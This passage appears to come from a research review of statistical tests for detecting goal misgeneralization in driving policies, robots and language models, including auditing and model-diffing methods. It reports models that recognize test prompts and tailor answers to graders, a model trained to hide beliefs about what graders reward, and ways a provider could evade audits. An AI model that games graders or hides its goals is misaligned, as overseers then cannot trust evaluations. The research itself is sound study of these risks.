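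With 200 labels, the test missed a small difference between two simulated groups in 16% of trials, compared with 82% for random labeling. With 100 brain scans, it missed the connection with amyloid in 10% of trials, compared with 32%. The advantage disappeared when there were enough labels for random labeling to work well. An ordinary test isn't suitable here because checking it repeatedly causes false alarms. Li, Berisha and Dasarathy (2025), in *Advanced Tutorial*, warn that a simple correction for the number of checks can make such a test extremely weak.

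In policy testing, the expert's action is the hardest part to obtain, but the betting test can use the same idea. The tester chooses a maze, then the bettor places a bet, and then the demonstrator runs the maze. The bettor can bet on u, the number from the rank test described earlier, which is uniform between 0 and 1 in every maze if H₀ is true. Suppose the bettor stakes half their wealth on u being below 0.1. At fair odds, their wealth is multiplied by 5.5 if they win and by 0.5 if they lose, so under H₀ they gain nothing on average.

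If the mouse hardly ever takes the demonstrator's route when the cheese is elsewhere, u will be close to 0 in those mazes. Two winning bets then multiply the bettor's wealth by about 30, which is enough to reject H₀. With random mazes and δ = 0.01, finding the first such maze takes about 100 demonstrator runs, and winning two bets takes about 200 more. A tester who notices that the cheese was in an unusual place in that first maze can choose two similar mazes and finish after about 102 runs. The first 100 or so are still needed unless the tester already has some idea where to look.

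### Inputs that look like tests

The most revealing inputs are often artificial, and a capable language model may recognize them as a test. Højmark and colleagues give examples from experiments in which the prompt stated what the grader and others wanted. One model decided that the grader's preference was a trap and followed OpenAI's leadership instead. Another chose what users wanted because it expected graders to reward that choice. The researchers selected these examples, so the examples don't show how often models reason this way, but such reasoning is one of the researchers' reasons for changing a model's beliefs through fine-tuning. They are unsure whether fine-tuning will keep working, because more capable models might notice that someone has changed their beliefs.

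The tester can check how easily a policy could recognize artificial inputs by running a classifier two-sample test on artificial prompts and prompts from real use. If a simple classifier can tell them apart 90% of the time, a capable model probably can too. An accuracy near 50% is less informative, because the model may notice something that the classifier misses.

The tester can also look for distinguishing inputs that occurred naturally. If the cheese is away from the corner in 0.1% of familiar mazes, a collection of 10,000 unused mazes contains about ten such mazes. A program can find them by checking where the cheese is, without looking at how the mouse or the demonstrator acted. The demonstrator then needs to run only those ten.

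## What have comparisons with human driving and robot demonstrations shown?

Developers of self-driving cars often score a policy by how closely it matches recorded human driving. They usually calculate an average distance instead of running a significance test, so their results don't show how often a two-sample test would reject H₀. The results do show whether policies that match the recordings also drive well. Robotics researchers have used MMD itself, but to compare a policy's latest plan with its previous one, not with a demonstrator's. Most of the failures in both fields look like capability failures, so these comparisons are indirect evidence about goal misgeneralization.

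### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

Open-loop evaluation scores a policy's actions in recorded situations. For example, the policy gets a frame from a recorded human drive and plans a path for the next few seconds. The next frame comes from the recording, whatever the policy planned. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy acts, usually in a simulator, and its actions determine what it sees next. Any test that uses only held-out demonstrations is open-loop.

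The two kinds of evaluation can disagree because of compounding error, which Ross and colleagues described, where one mistake leads to more. A policy that drifts half a meter from the center of its lane, for instance, has few recorded examples of how to steer back, because the human driver was rarely there. In open-loop evaluation, each new frame puts the car back on the human's path, so the errors never build up.

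Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, measured this effect at junctions in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs real streets from driving data. They checked how often a model called garage planned to be outside a one-meter corridor around the human driver's path two seconds later. It did so in 12% of frames when planning from positions it had reached by itself, but in 2–3% when planning from the human's positions, which is the figure a tester with only the recordings would see.

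Closed-loop evaluation has a different weakness, because a recorded driver can't react to anything new. Another simulator, HUGSIM, adds vehicles to most of its scenes, some of which steer toward the car. When Gao and colleagues replayed the human drives there, the drives scored 0.88 out of 1 without the extra vehicles and 0.15 with them. Recordings are therefore a poor reference once the scene changes, and the tester needs a driver in the simulator or a written standard for good driving.

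### Copying a by-product of the action

A policy can also match the recordings for the wrong reason. In 2019, Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described causal confusion, in which a policy predicts the expert's action from a by-product of that action instead of its cause. In their example, the camera's view includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on will match the recordings almost perfectly, even if it does not respond to pedestrians.

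Suppose the driver brakes once a minute for three seconds, the camera records ten frames per second, and the light responds one frame late. The policy then starts and stops braking one frame after the driver does, so it agrees with the driver in 598 of every 600 frames. But when the policy drives the car, the light is off at the start, so the policy never brakes and the light never comes on.

A test could still catch this policy on familiar inputs if it is restricted to frames where the light is off. In those frames, the driver starts braking once a minute and the policy never does. After six minutes there are six disagreements, all in the same direction, which gives a p-value of 2/64, or about 0.03. Comparing how often the driver and the policy brake overall would not reveal the difference, because both brake in 30 frames per minute. A tester who doesn't suspect the light could miss the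 difference, because the light may take up only a few pixels of the camera image.

Never braking is closer to a capability failure than to goal misgeneralization, because the car isn't competently pursuing some other goal. But the failure arises in the same way as a proxy goal, because two different rules fit nearly all of the recordings.

Real driving data seem to contain similar shortcuts. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, describe an earlier result on nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives. A simple network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no view of the road, scored as well as the best models of the time. Speed and acceleration largely result from what the driver was already doing.

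A developer can also look for the demonstrations that teach a shortcut. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents CUPID, a method that estimates how much a robot's success rate would change if a given demonstration were removed from the training data. Removing the most harmful demonstrations can help a policy that has learned a misleading correlation. But CUPID requires running the policy and recording which runs succeed. The demonstrations alone don't provide this information, because the robot completes the task in all of them.

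### Does distance from the human path predict good driving?

Wang and colleagues combined published results from two benchmarks. NAVSIM is open-loop and scores a four-second plan for each recorded frame. Bench2Drive is closed-loop and runs the policy on 220 short simulated routes, where other vehicles react to it. Bench2Drive's Driving Score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by a penalty for each infraction.

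Wang and colleagues compared this score with the average distance between the planned path and the human's path for seven methods. UniAD had the smallest distance, 0.73 meters, but the second-worst Driving Score, 38. Hydra-NeXt had a distance of 0.92 meters and the best score, 66. If a smaller distance always meant a higher score, the rank correlation would be −1. Wang and colleagues report −0.36 with a p-value of 0.43, while the values in their table give about −0.14. With only seven methods, neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero.

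They then tried NAVSIM's own score, which ignores distance and checks whether a plan is safe and useful:

score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC is lower if the plan causes a collision, and DAC is lower if the car leaves the drivable area. Both multiply the rest of the score, so a serious violation can reduce the whole score to zero. TTC measures whether the car leaves enough time to avoid a collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress along the route. Across eight methods, the rank correlation between this score and the Driving Score was 0.90 (p = 0.002).

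With so few methods, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98. The contrast with the result for distance is also less clear than it looks, because only three methods appear in both comparisons and the two sets of Driving Scores treat slow driving differently.

These results support judging a plan by its consequences rather than by its distance from the human's plan. But someone must then define good driving, and the main attraction of testing H₀ was that it needs no such definition. Average distance is also a much cruder comparison than a two-sample test, because it penalizes even a perfect copy of a driver whose choices vary. Its weak result therefore doesn't show that a conditional two-sample test would also predict driving quality badly.

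Even the safety-based score was notably wrong about one method, SafeDrive, which had the best results of the eight for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping its distance, but came fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its caution. Driving slightly too slowly for four seconds lowers a plan's progress score by perhaps 2%, but over a whole route it can make the car miss a green light, fall behind, collect penalties for slow driving and run out of time. They call this the snowball effect, though their correlations can't prove that it caused SafeDrive's result.

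Work by Waymo found that, within one family of models, open-loop error and closed-loop failures fall together in a regular way as data and computing power increase. This relationship did not hold across families. Open-loop scores may therefore be more useful for comparing checkpoints of one policy than policies with different designs.

### Near-human scores and failed turns

Later results make the correlation of 0.90 look less general. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model, and tested it and other models in 433 AlpaSim scenes. A run scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays from its route, and up to 1 otherwise. The table compares these scores with NAVSIM's.

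| Model | NAVSIM, open-loop | AlpaSim, closed-loop | Trained in AlpaSim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.349 | No |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 | No |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.185 | No |
| garage | 88.6 | 0.774 | Yes |
| Lao Siji | 88.5 | 0.907 | Yes |
| openpilot, unmodified | 82.0 | 0.377 | No |

The rank correlation between the two scores is −0.6, so the models with better plans tended to drive worse. Training explains much of this, because the two models that drove best had trained in AlpaSim. The researchers also used these 433 scenes to choose between versions of Lao Siji, which probably raised its score, although it came third in a competition with hidden test scenes. Among the four models that had not trained in AlpaSim, the NAVSIM score did not predict their ranking, but four models are too few to show that it never does.

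*LaWanle*, by some of the same researchers, focuses on turns. Four released models planned turns successfully in 86–95% of NAVSIM cases, but passed only 9–68% of turns in three closed-loop simulators, even under a more lenient rule. Recorded human drives passed 88–100%. For most models, the problem was specific to turning. In the Odyssey simulator, four of the models passed 33–56% of turns and 87–91% of equally long stretches of straight road.

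To find out why, Gao and colleagues started the car at slightly different positions, angles and speeds before the same turn. For most models, whether the car passed or failed depended on the start on 23–41% of turns. Ten meters before the junction, the failing runs usually looked much like the passing ones. Inside the junction, the failing car's heading drifted away from the human's.

They then changed the car's heading directly, turning it by 4° as it entered the junction. This made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise passed, but only when the car pointed to one particular side. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimeters caused one failure in 176 runs. In the opposite experiment, they took 71 failed turns and rotated each plan to cancel the car's heading error. The median rotation was only 0.7° in one simulator and 1.8° in the other, but 36 of the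 71 turns then finished without incident. When the plans were rotated by the same amount in a random direction, only three did.

A consistent error of a degree or two in the wrong direction can therefore determine whether a turn succeeds. A tolerance based on the differences between human drivers might hide an error this small.

In AlpaSim, WA-JEPA didn't take the turn at all in 42% of cases, more often than it left the road. Missing a turn looks less like poor vehicle control. A car that drives smoothly past its turn could be following a proxy goal, such as staying on the current road, which leads to the same driving as following the route except at junctions. It could also have misread the scene. Gao and colleagues didn't try to distinguish these explanations.

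Their training experiments suggest that the remedy is partly to train the policy on situations it reaches by itself. Their adapted version of openpilot passed 19% of AlpaSim turns at first and 51% after further training on human recordings. Adding labels for situations it reached while driving raised the share to 76%. Training on artificial errors helped less. After training on examples of recovering from a push off course, the policy corrected 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a version trained equally long without those examples, but it didn't do better on ordinary turns in any of the three simulators. A good result on artificially disturbed inputs may therefore say little about the errors that a policy makes by itself.

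### Comparing a robot's plan with its previous plan

Many robots now use generative policies, which draw each plan at random from a distribution of possible plans. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced STAC, a method for detecting when such a policy is failing. In a typical task, the robot plans 16 steps, carries out the first four, and then makes a new plan. The old and new plans overlap by 12 steps, and they should agree on those steps if the task is going as the policy predicted.

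A single pair of plans can differ by chance, for example because the robot can go around an obstacle on either side. STAC therefore draws between 32 and 256 plans each time and compares the two distributions, using MMD or a similar distance. It adds up these distances during the run:

η = D(plans₁, plans₂) + D(plans₂, plans₃) + D(plans₃, plans₄) + …

STAC raises an alarm when η exceeds a threshold. Agia and colleagues recorded 50 successful runs in familiar conditions and set the threshold so that 95% of them ended with η below it. By the same ranking argument as in a permutation test, a new successful run from the same distribution should cause a false alarm only about 5% of the time. Checking η at every step doesn't raise this rate, because η never decreases during a run. For a real robot they had only ten successful runs. A new run has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding all ten, so no threshold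 taken from those runs could guarantee a false alarm rate of 5% or less.

This does not test H₀, because both sets of plans come from the policy and neither comes from the demonstrator. The threshold also allows for ordinary differences between plans instead of requiring exact equality.

Agia and colleagues tried setting the threshold from the demonstrations instead of the policy's own runs, and false alarms increased significantly. They attribute this to compounding error. Even when the policy succeeds, it visits situations slightly different from the demonstrator's, and its plans change more there. A tester who compared whole robot runs with demonstrations could likewise reject good policies along with bad ones.

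### Erratic failures and smooth failures

Agia and colleagues divide failures into two kinds. In an erratic failure, the robot keeps changing its plan and may jerk or knock things over. In a smooth failure, which they call a task progression failure, it acts consistently but doesn't accomplish the task. It might stall, drift away or put an object in the wrong place. They caused failures by changing the size or position of objects beyond the range in the demonstrations.

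| Task | Kind of failure | Failures caught by STAC | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two robot arms close a box | Erratic | 99% | 6% |
| Two robot arms close a box | Smooth | 65% | 3% |
| Two robot arms cover a box with a blanket | Smooth | 12% | 7% |
| A real robot pushes a chair under a table | Not separated | 80% | 10% |

Across both simulated tasks, STAC caught 44% of smooth failures. The real-robot result comes from only ten failed and ten successful runs, and from a version of STAC that uses Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of MMD.

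Smooth failures resemble goal misgeneralization because the policy acts consistently but achieves the wrong result. Suppose the mouse plans several steps ahead and always runs to the corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, each new plan still leads to the corner and agrees with the previous one. The distances stay small, so STAC raises no alarm as the mouse runs past the cheese. Setting the threshold from the mouse's successful runs doesn't help, because the mouse ran to the corner in those runs too.

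The resemblance doesn't prove that these robots had learned a wrong goal. A robot that puts the blanket beside the box may have learned a proxy goal, such as putting the blanket where the box usually was, or it may have misjudged the box's position. To find out which, researchers could move the box to many positions and check whether the blanket always lands in the same place.

To catch smooth failures, Agia and colleagues added a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images. It classified whether the robot was failing from a video of the run and a description of the task. Together with STAC, it caught 93% of smooth failures, but the false alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points. In 2024, GPT-4o performed best on one task and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the other, and current models would probably do better. The model could catch failures that STAC missed because the task description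 let it compare the robot's behavior with the intended goal, whereas STAC could compare that behavior only with the robot's own plans.

This combination also detects failures as they happen instead of predicting them, which Agia lists as a limitation.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Newer detectors are faster and somewhat more accurate. Their developers count a run as a failure if the robot doesn't complete the task, so the results don't distinguish clumsy policies from any that pursued a wrong goal.

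In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared nine warning signals. They scored each signal by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successful runs it didn't flag. Random guessing would score 50%. Averaged across tasks, the best signal for each task scored about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. These figures are optimistic, because a developer wouldn't know beforehand which signal would work best.

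The most reliable signal, logpZO, measures how unusual the robot's observations are compared with those in successful runs. It took 0.04 seconds per step in one task, while STAC took 1.45 seconds. STAC's alarms usually came after a successful run would have finished, which is too late to be useful.

But unusual observations don't always lead to failure. When Xu and colleagues set thresholds using only familiar conditions, most signals raised too many false alarms on real robots in unfamiliar conditions. Some flagged almost every successful run. Many of those runs were slow or jerky, so the researchers suggest that some should perhaps count as failures.

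Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, tried to solve this by combining two signals. Their detector, FIPER, raises an alarm only if the observations have been unfamiliar for some time and the policy's actions have also been uncertain. They compared it with earlier detectors on three simulated and two real tasks. An alarm time of 30% means the alarm came, on average, after 30% of a run's time limit.

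| Detector | Average balanced accuracy | Average alarm time |
|---|---|---|
| STAC | 68% | 42% |
| logpZO | 69% | 35% |
| FIPER | 78% | 30% |

FIPER caught about nine in ten failures, but it also flagged about a third of successful runs. When either signal alone could raise the alarm, it caught slightly more failures but flagged more than half of the successful runs.

Römer and colleagues also found a reason to be cautious about STAC's original results. Failed runs often last longer than successful ones, so a running total of inconsistency scores will eventually exceed the threshold even if the plans are no more inconsistent than usual. In their comparison, adding up scores over the whole run worked much better on tasks where failures took longer than successes. FIPER adds up only the most recent scores, which gives earlier alarms.

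Requiring both an unfamiliar observation and uncertain actions makes FIPER more accurate, but it would probably also make FIPER miss a confident policy with the wrong goal. When the cheese is in an unusual place, the mouse may receive an unfamiliar observation, but it is not uncertain about going to the corner, so only one condition holds. FIPER might not even detect the unfamiliar observation, because it measures familiarity using the policy's own image features, and the CoinRun agent's features seemed to leave out the coin.

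*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) learns from failures as well as successes, by training a small network on labeled robot runs. At each new plan, the network receives the difference between the overlapping parts of the last two plans, the overall size of the planned movements, the time elapsed and a description of the task. Unlike the original STAC, it needs only one new plan at each step.

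Huang and colleagues tested how well ActProbe could tell failures from successes after the first quarter of a run. On tasks that were not in its training data, its AUC was between 0.71 and 0.76 in four combinations of policy and simulator. A version of STAC that also uses single plans had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.74 in the three combinations where it could run. The improvement is useful, but even with an AUC of 0.76, ActProbe gives the successful run the higher failure score in about a quarter of random pairs of one success and one failure.

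Learning from failures doesn't add information missing from the inputs. A mouse running confidently to the corner produces consistent plans of ordinary size, whether or not the cheese is there. The elapsed time might trigger an alarm once the mouse has sat in an empty corner for longer than a successful run takes, but by then the mouse has already failed to reach the cheese.

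## What have tests on language models shown?

Most two-sample tests on language models compare two models, rather than a model with demonstrations. A customer may want to check that an online service runs the model it advertises, or a developer may want to know what fine-tuning changed. Both models can answer the same prompts as often as the tester likes, whereas a human expert has usually answered each prompt only once. The results therefore show how much data the tests need under favorable conditions, and how often they raise false alarms under those conditions. They provide little direct evidence about goals, because many of the changes tested, such as rounding a model's weights, have nothing to do with goals.

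### Checking which model a service runs

Gao and colleagues at Stanford developed model equality testing, which uses the kernel described earlier that counts the positions where two responses have the same token. It compares only responses to the same prompt, so a difference in the mix of prompts can't cause a rejection. In the main experiments, models continued 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages. The test used up to 50 tokens of each response and about 10 responses per prompt, or 250 from each model.

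The researchers altered several models in known ways and tested whether they could tell them from the originals. The changes included quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, and watermarking, which shifts the choice of words to leave a hidden signature. The median power, or probability of detecting a change, was 77.4%, but it varied greatly from model to model.

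| Model | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | Watermark | No change (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 93% | 79% | 100% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 62% | 5% |
| Llama-3 70B | 100% | 100% | 97% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 72% | 4% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12% | 6% | 43% | 6% |

False alarms stayed close to the intended 5%. But 250 responses were nearly always enough to detect 8-bit weights in one Llama model and almost never enough in another, and a tester couldn't have known this beforehand.

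The kernel can also miss differences between models because it compares each position separately. Suppose one model answers "left is safe" half the time and "right is dangerous" the other half, while a second model splits evenly between "left is dangerous" and "right is safe". The two models have the same word frequencies at each position, so the MMD is zero even though their advice is reversed.

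Fine-tuning was easier to detect than the table might suggest. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples of either Wikipedia text or computer code. After one pass through the data (42 training steps), the test distinguished the new model from the original more than half the time, even when the model had trained on code and the test used Wikipedia prompts. Training on one subject can therefore detectably change a model's output on another, even early in training. But harmless training also changes the output, so a developer who compares each checkpoint with the original model should expect the test to find a difference almost every time.

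In the summer of 2024, the researchers used the test to audit 31 versions of Llama models offered by nine companies, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven of the versions differed from the weights Meta had published, some by as much as a different model would.

### Small changes and honest copies

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined how a dishonest company might evade such audits. When they used model equality testing to detect 8-bit weights in smaller models, its power stayed below 0.2 and was usually near 0.05, no better than rejecting at random. The table shows the same weakness for Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 9B.

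The test worked better on larger models, but its power fell to about 0.05 when Cai and colleagues mixed the responses so that only 20% came from the 8-bit version and the rest from the original. The data needed grow with the inverse square of that share, as they do when distinguishing inputs are rare, so a 20% mixture takes roughly 25 times as much data as responses from the 8-bit version alone. A policy that follows a proxy goal in a fifth of its runs and the intended goal in the others would be equally hard to detect.

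Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognize compressed models, using 10,000 responses from each version. In all 32 combinations of model, compression and classifier, accuracy on new responses was between 48% and 52%. With 1,000 new responses from each version, even the highest accuracy (51.65%) would not have been significant. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy. The kernel test probably does better on compressed models because it compares several responses to the same prompt, while variation between prompts makes the task harder for a classifier that is given one response at a time.

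The tests can also raise false alarms, because two companies can run identical weights and still produce different text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists possible causes, including the graphics chip, the version of its software and compiler settings. Cai and colleagues asked several services and their own computers for the most likely response to each of 100 prompts, which should remove any randomness. The responses from the services never matched the local ones exactly. They also point to large MMD values between copies of the same model, even from a reputable service such as Together.ai, and conclude that the test can't be fully trusted. That may be too pessimistic, because every Together.ai model had passed the audit by Gao and colleagues.

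One remedy is to allow for several honest versions of the model. Gao and colleagues compared each service with the 32-bit and 16-bit versions, and flagged it only if it differed significantly from both. This keeps false alarms at the chosen level if the service runs either version, though it reduces power. *API-TAIL* (2026) extends the idea to the many legitimate ways of running a model. It met its target for false alarms on all 26 ordinary honest services, and it detected a substitute that produced 10% of responses with a few hundred requests. A substitute that differs more from the original is easier to detect, so this is consistent with the result for 20% mixtures.

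A tester with demonstrations from several experts could do the same and reject a policy only if it differs from every expert. But a policy trained on all their demonstrations may learn a mixture. If one expert always passes an obstacle on the left and another always on the right, a good imitator might choose each side half the time. It would differ from both experts, so the tester would reject it.

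### Scoring a single trait

In behavioral shift auditing, Richter and colleagues compare two models on one trait of their responses, such as toxicity. A program gives each response a score between 0 and 1 for that trait, and a betting test with a tolerance, as described earlier, compares the two models' scores. A small neural network places the bets, learning from each batch of scores how to bet on the next.

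The researchers fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to remove their safety training, and saved ten checkpoints of each. With its tolerance set to zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test distinguished even the closest Llama-3 checkpoints from the original in almost 80% of attempts. It needed fewer prompts for checkpoints that had changed more. When both sets of responses came from the same model, the test raised a false alarm in fewer than 5% of attempts, even with 4,000 prompts.

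They then fine-tuned Llama-3 on five groups of ordinary tasks, which made it more toxic in all five cases. The group that combined describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences raised toxicity most, to above that of a model other developers had deliberately trained to refuse less. When the tolerance covered only the effect of different sampling settings, the test detected a change in all five models. As the tolerance approached a model's true distance from the original, the test detected a change less often, as it should.

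For translation, Richter and colleagues set the tolerance to the change caused by adding a few worked examples to the prompt. The examples raised Llama-3's average score for matching reference translations from 0.168 to 0.177. A specialized multilingual model, Aya-23-8B, scored 0.297, and the test detected the difference in nearly every run after 100 prompts.

These sample sizes are small enough for many developers, but someone must name the trait and find a way to score it. Richter and colleagues also say that their test isn't designed for isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger that rarely appears in ordinary prompts. They add that nobody yet knows how to reliably score some important traits, such as deception.

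### Comparing meanings

In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) ask a model the same question many times, change something, and ask again. They convert each response into an embedding and measure how similar the embeddings are, because responses that mean the same, such as "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy", can have few words in the same positions. If responses from before and after the change are less similar to each other than the earlier responses are to one another, the change has had an effect. They calculate the p-value with a permutation test.

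In one experiment, researchers put an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" before a medical question. They expected medical roles to make little difference and roles such as a comedian or a child to make more. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the eight tests with medical roles was significant, compared with five of the eight with other roles. Seven smaller models showed no such pattern, with 7 of 28 tests significant for medical roles and 6 of 28 for other roles.

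The same design could test for a proxy goal without a demonstrator. In another experiment, Rauba and colleagues changed patient details that shouldn't affect medical advice, such as the name, and details that should, such as the cholesterol level. A good model's advice changes only in response to the second kind. The tester has to know which details matter, but not what the right advice is.

Failing to find a significant difference between two models doesn't prove that they are similar. Rauba and colleagues compared several models' answers with GPT-4's and found a significant difference only for SmolLM and Llama-3.1, though the others were certainly not copies of GPT-4. Gao and colleagues, using 250 responses spread over 25 prompts, could distinguish every pair of models outside the Llama family every time.

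### Comparing choices instead of words

The AgentProv test by Wang and colleagues comes closest to comparing policies in the usual sense, because it measures what a model does. Each of 20 tasks offers several tools that would work equally well, such as three email services, and the test records which one the model picks. With 50 attempts per task, it distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 models and never found a difference between a model and itself. With 10 attempts per task, it still distinguished 94% of pairs.

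Choices are also less sensitive than words to irrelevant changes. Companies often add hidden instructions to a customer's prompt. Wang and colleagues tested five models with and without each of three such instructions, which ranged from a single space to a customer-service script of about 50 tokens.

| Test | Rejections in 15 comparisons |
|---|---|
| Model equality testing | 10 |
| Rank test | 8 |
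| AgentProv | 1 |

Wang and colleagues count these as false alarms because the weights hadn't changed. But whether a rejection is a mistake depends on the null hypothesis, and the text-based tests may have been right, since the instructions can change how a model writes. A developer who cares about goals would usually rather ignore such changes in wording, so comparing decisions is a better starting point. With only five models, though, the exact percentages are uncertain.

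One small experiment in the same paper nearly carries out the proposed test. To see whether a cheap model could pass for a better one, the researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on the tool choices of one with 7 billion, which is behavior cloning with the larger model as the demonstrator. The test found no significant difference between the copy and the larger model on the 48 training tasks (p = 1.00), but it did find one on 12 new tasks (p = 0.013). The researchers tested only one copy, and it is unclear whether that copy had learned a different preference or was too small to learn the right one.

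### Putting the difference into words

Several recent methods, known as model diffing, describe what has changed in a model, for example "the new model gives riskier financial advice". A developer can't learn this from a p-value.

In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), a language model reads about 20 pairs of responses and describes a possible difference between the two sources. A second language model then scores how well responses to other prompts fit that description, without being told which source each response came from. Because the description is tested on new responses, the test is valid even if the description is speculative. A tester who tries many descriptions still has to correct for the number tried.

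*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of describing the differences between two sources of responses. In the first, a language model notes differences between paired responses, and a program groups similar notes. In the second, another model processes the responses, and a sparse autoencoder breaks that model's activations into features people can often interpret. The method then looks for features that appear more often in one source. Both methods used responses to 1,000 real user prompts, and a language model checked the descriptions on 500 others.

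The researchers tried this on a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, which causes emergent misalignment. With both methods, they found that the model gave harmful advice. The description applied to only 17 of the 500 new prompts (3.4%), but in all 17 the judge attributed the harmful advice to the right model. If the two models were equally likely to give such advice, the chance of 17 out of 17 in either direction would be about 1 in 65,000, so a few cases are enough to confirm a difference once someone has described it correctly.

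The other test case was a Gemma model that researchers had trained to assume its user is female. The methods correctly detected that the model wrote shorter, less detailed answers and sometimes repeated itself, but neither detected the assumption. Kempf and colleagues found afterwards that few of the prompts gave the model an opportunity to reveal its assumption, and that it rarely did so even on those. The distinguishing share was therefore very small, and a better method of description could not have made up for that.

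### Agents that choose their own prompts

A language model that writes its own prompts might find rare situations that a fixed set of prompts misses. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that questions two models for up to ten rounds, asking for up to five responses at a time, and then reports a difference or states that it found none. The researchers run it 50 times from different starting prompts.

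In one test, when asked for a short story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash wrote only about men and often named them Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the character's sex and name.

To check the agent, the researchers gave models odd habits that appeared only under certain conditions. The agent worked out, for instance, that one model replied in French to short English prompts. It was generally better at spotting the habit than the condition. When a model changed its indentation of Python code only in response to prompts that mentioned an animal, the agent reported the change but didn't notice that it depended on the mention of an animal. For a proxy goal, the condition is often the more important part, because the developer can use it to identify which inputs are distinguishing. An agent that could question only the altered model nearly always did worse than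 one that could compare it with the original, so a reference helps even without a formal test.

The agent also missed the Gemma model's assumption about its user, although it could have asked what to wear to a wedding, one of the questions the assumption was meant to affect. Like the other methods, it found shorter answers and plainer formatting. Google DeepMind attributes the miss to a flaw in the Gemma model, whose training had also caused many changes that were easier to notice. That is a fair defense of the agent, but ordinary training can cause noticeable side effects too, so a developer could face the same problem.

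When both models were identical, the agent seldom reported a difference. That low rate isn't guaranteed, because an agent that tries many prompts can still mistake chance variation for a real difference. Google DeepMind expects fewer false alarms if one agent proposes differences and a separate one checks them.

### Reading changes in probability

All these methods detect a change only when it appears in what a model writes or does. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) looks at the probabilities instead. At each position in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Diff Mining runs a model and its fine-tuned version on the same ordinary web text and subtracts one set of logits from the other. It lists the 100 tokens with the largest increase at each position, then counts which tokens appear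 in these lists most often. A typical run covers the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts.

Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "chocolate" in the middle of a news article from one in a million to one in 100,000. A tester would have to read hundreds of thousands of sampled tokens to have a good chance of seeing the word a few times. But its logit has risen by about 2.3 relative to those of other tokens, and Diff Mining can measure that increase directly at every position.

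The most demanding trial used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what automated graders reward, and then to hide them. One belief was that graders prefer recipes with chocolate, even when it doesn't belong. Diff Mining's top tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs and included "chocolate", the programming language "Kotlin" and the names of several chemical elements. A belief about color words in Spanish answers showed up only when Kocher and colleagues used Spanish or multilingual text.

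Connecting a token with a belief is easier if you already have the list of beliefs. In a fairer check, an AI agent received the tokens and had to guess what a model had been fine-tuned on. It guessed better with these tokens than with tokens from an earlier method based on activations, even when the training data contained twice as much unrelated text as relevant text.

Still, a token suggests a topic rather than a goal. An auditor can't tell from "Kotlin" whether the model predicts that graders will like or dislike a certain kind of Kotlin code. In a maze described in words, "corner" might become more likely both for a mouse that seeks the corner and for one that has only learned that the cheese is usually there.

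### Which methods could use demonstrations?

The methods differ in what the tester must choose beforehand, what access they require and how they limit false alarms. The last column shows which could work with a human expert who has answered each prompt once.

| Method | Chosen in advance | Access | False alarms | One recorded answer per prompt enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Prompts, kernel | Text | Limited by the test | No |
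| Behavioral shift auditing | Prompts, trait, scorer, tolerance | Text | Limited, however often the tester checks | Yes |
| Embedding test by Rauba and colleagues | Prompt, change to test, similarity measure | Text | Limited by the test | No |
| AgentProv | Tasks with equivalent tools | Tool choices | Limited by the test | No |
| Proposing a difference, then testing it | Prompts | Text | Limited if corrected for the number of proposals | Yes |
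| Grouped notes or sparse autoencoder | Prompts | Text | Checked on new prompts, no set limit | Yes |
| Diffing agent | Starting prompts | Live access to both models | Measured on identical models, no set limit | No |
| Diff Mining | Ordinary text | Logits from both models, same tokens | No limit | No |

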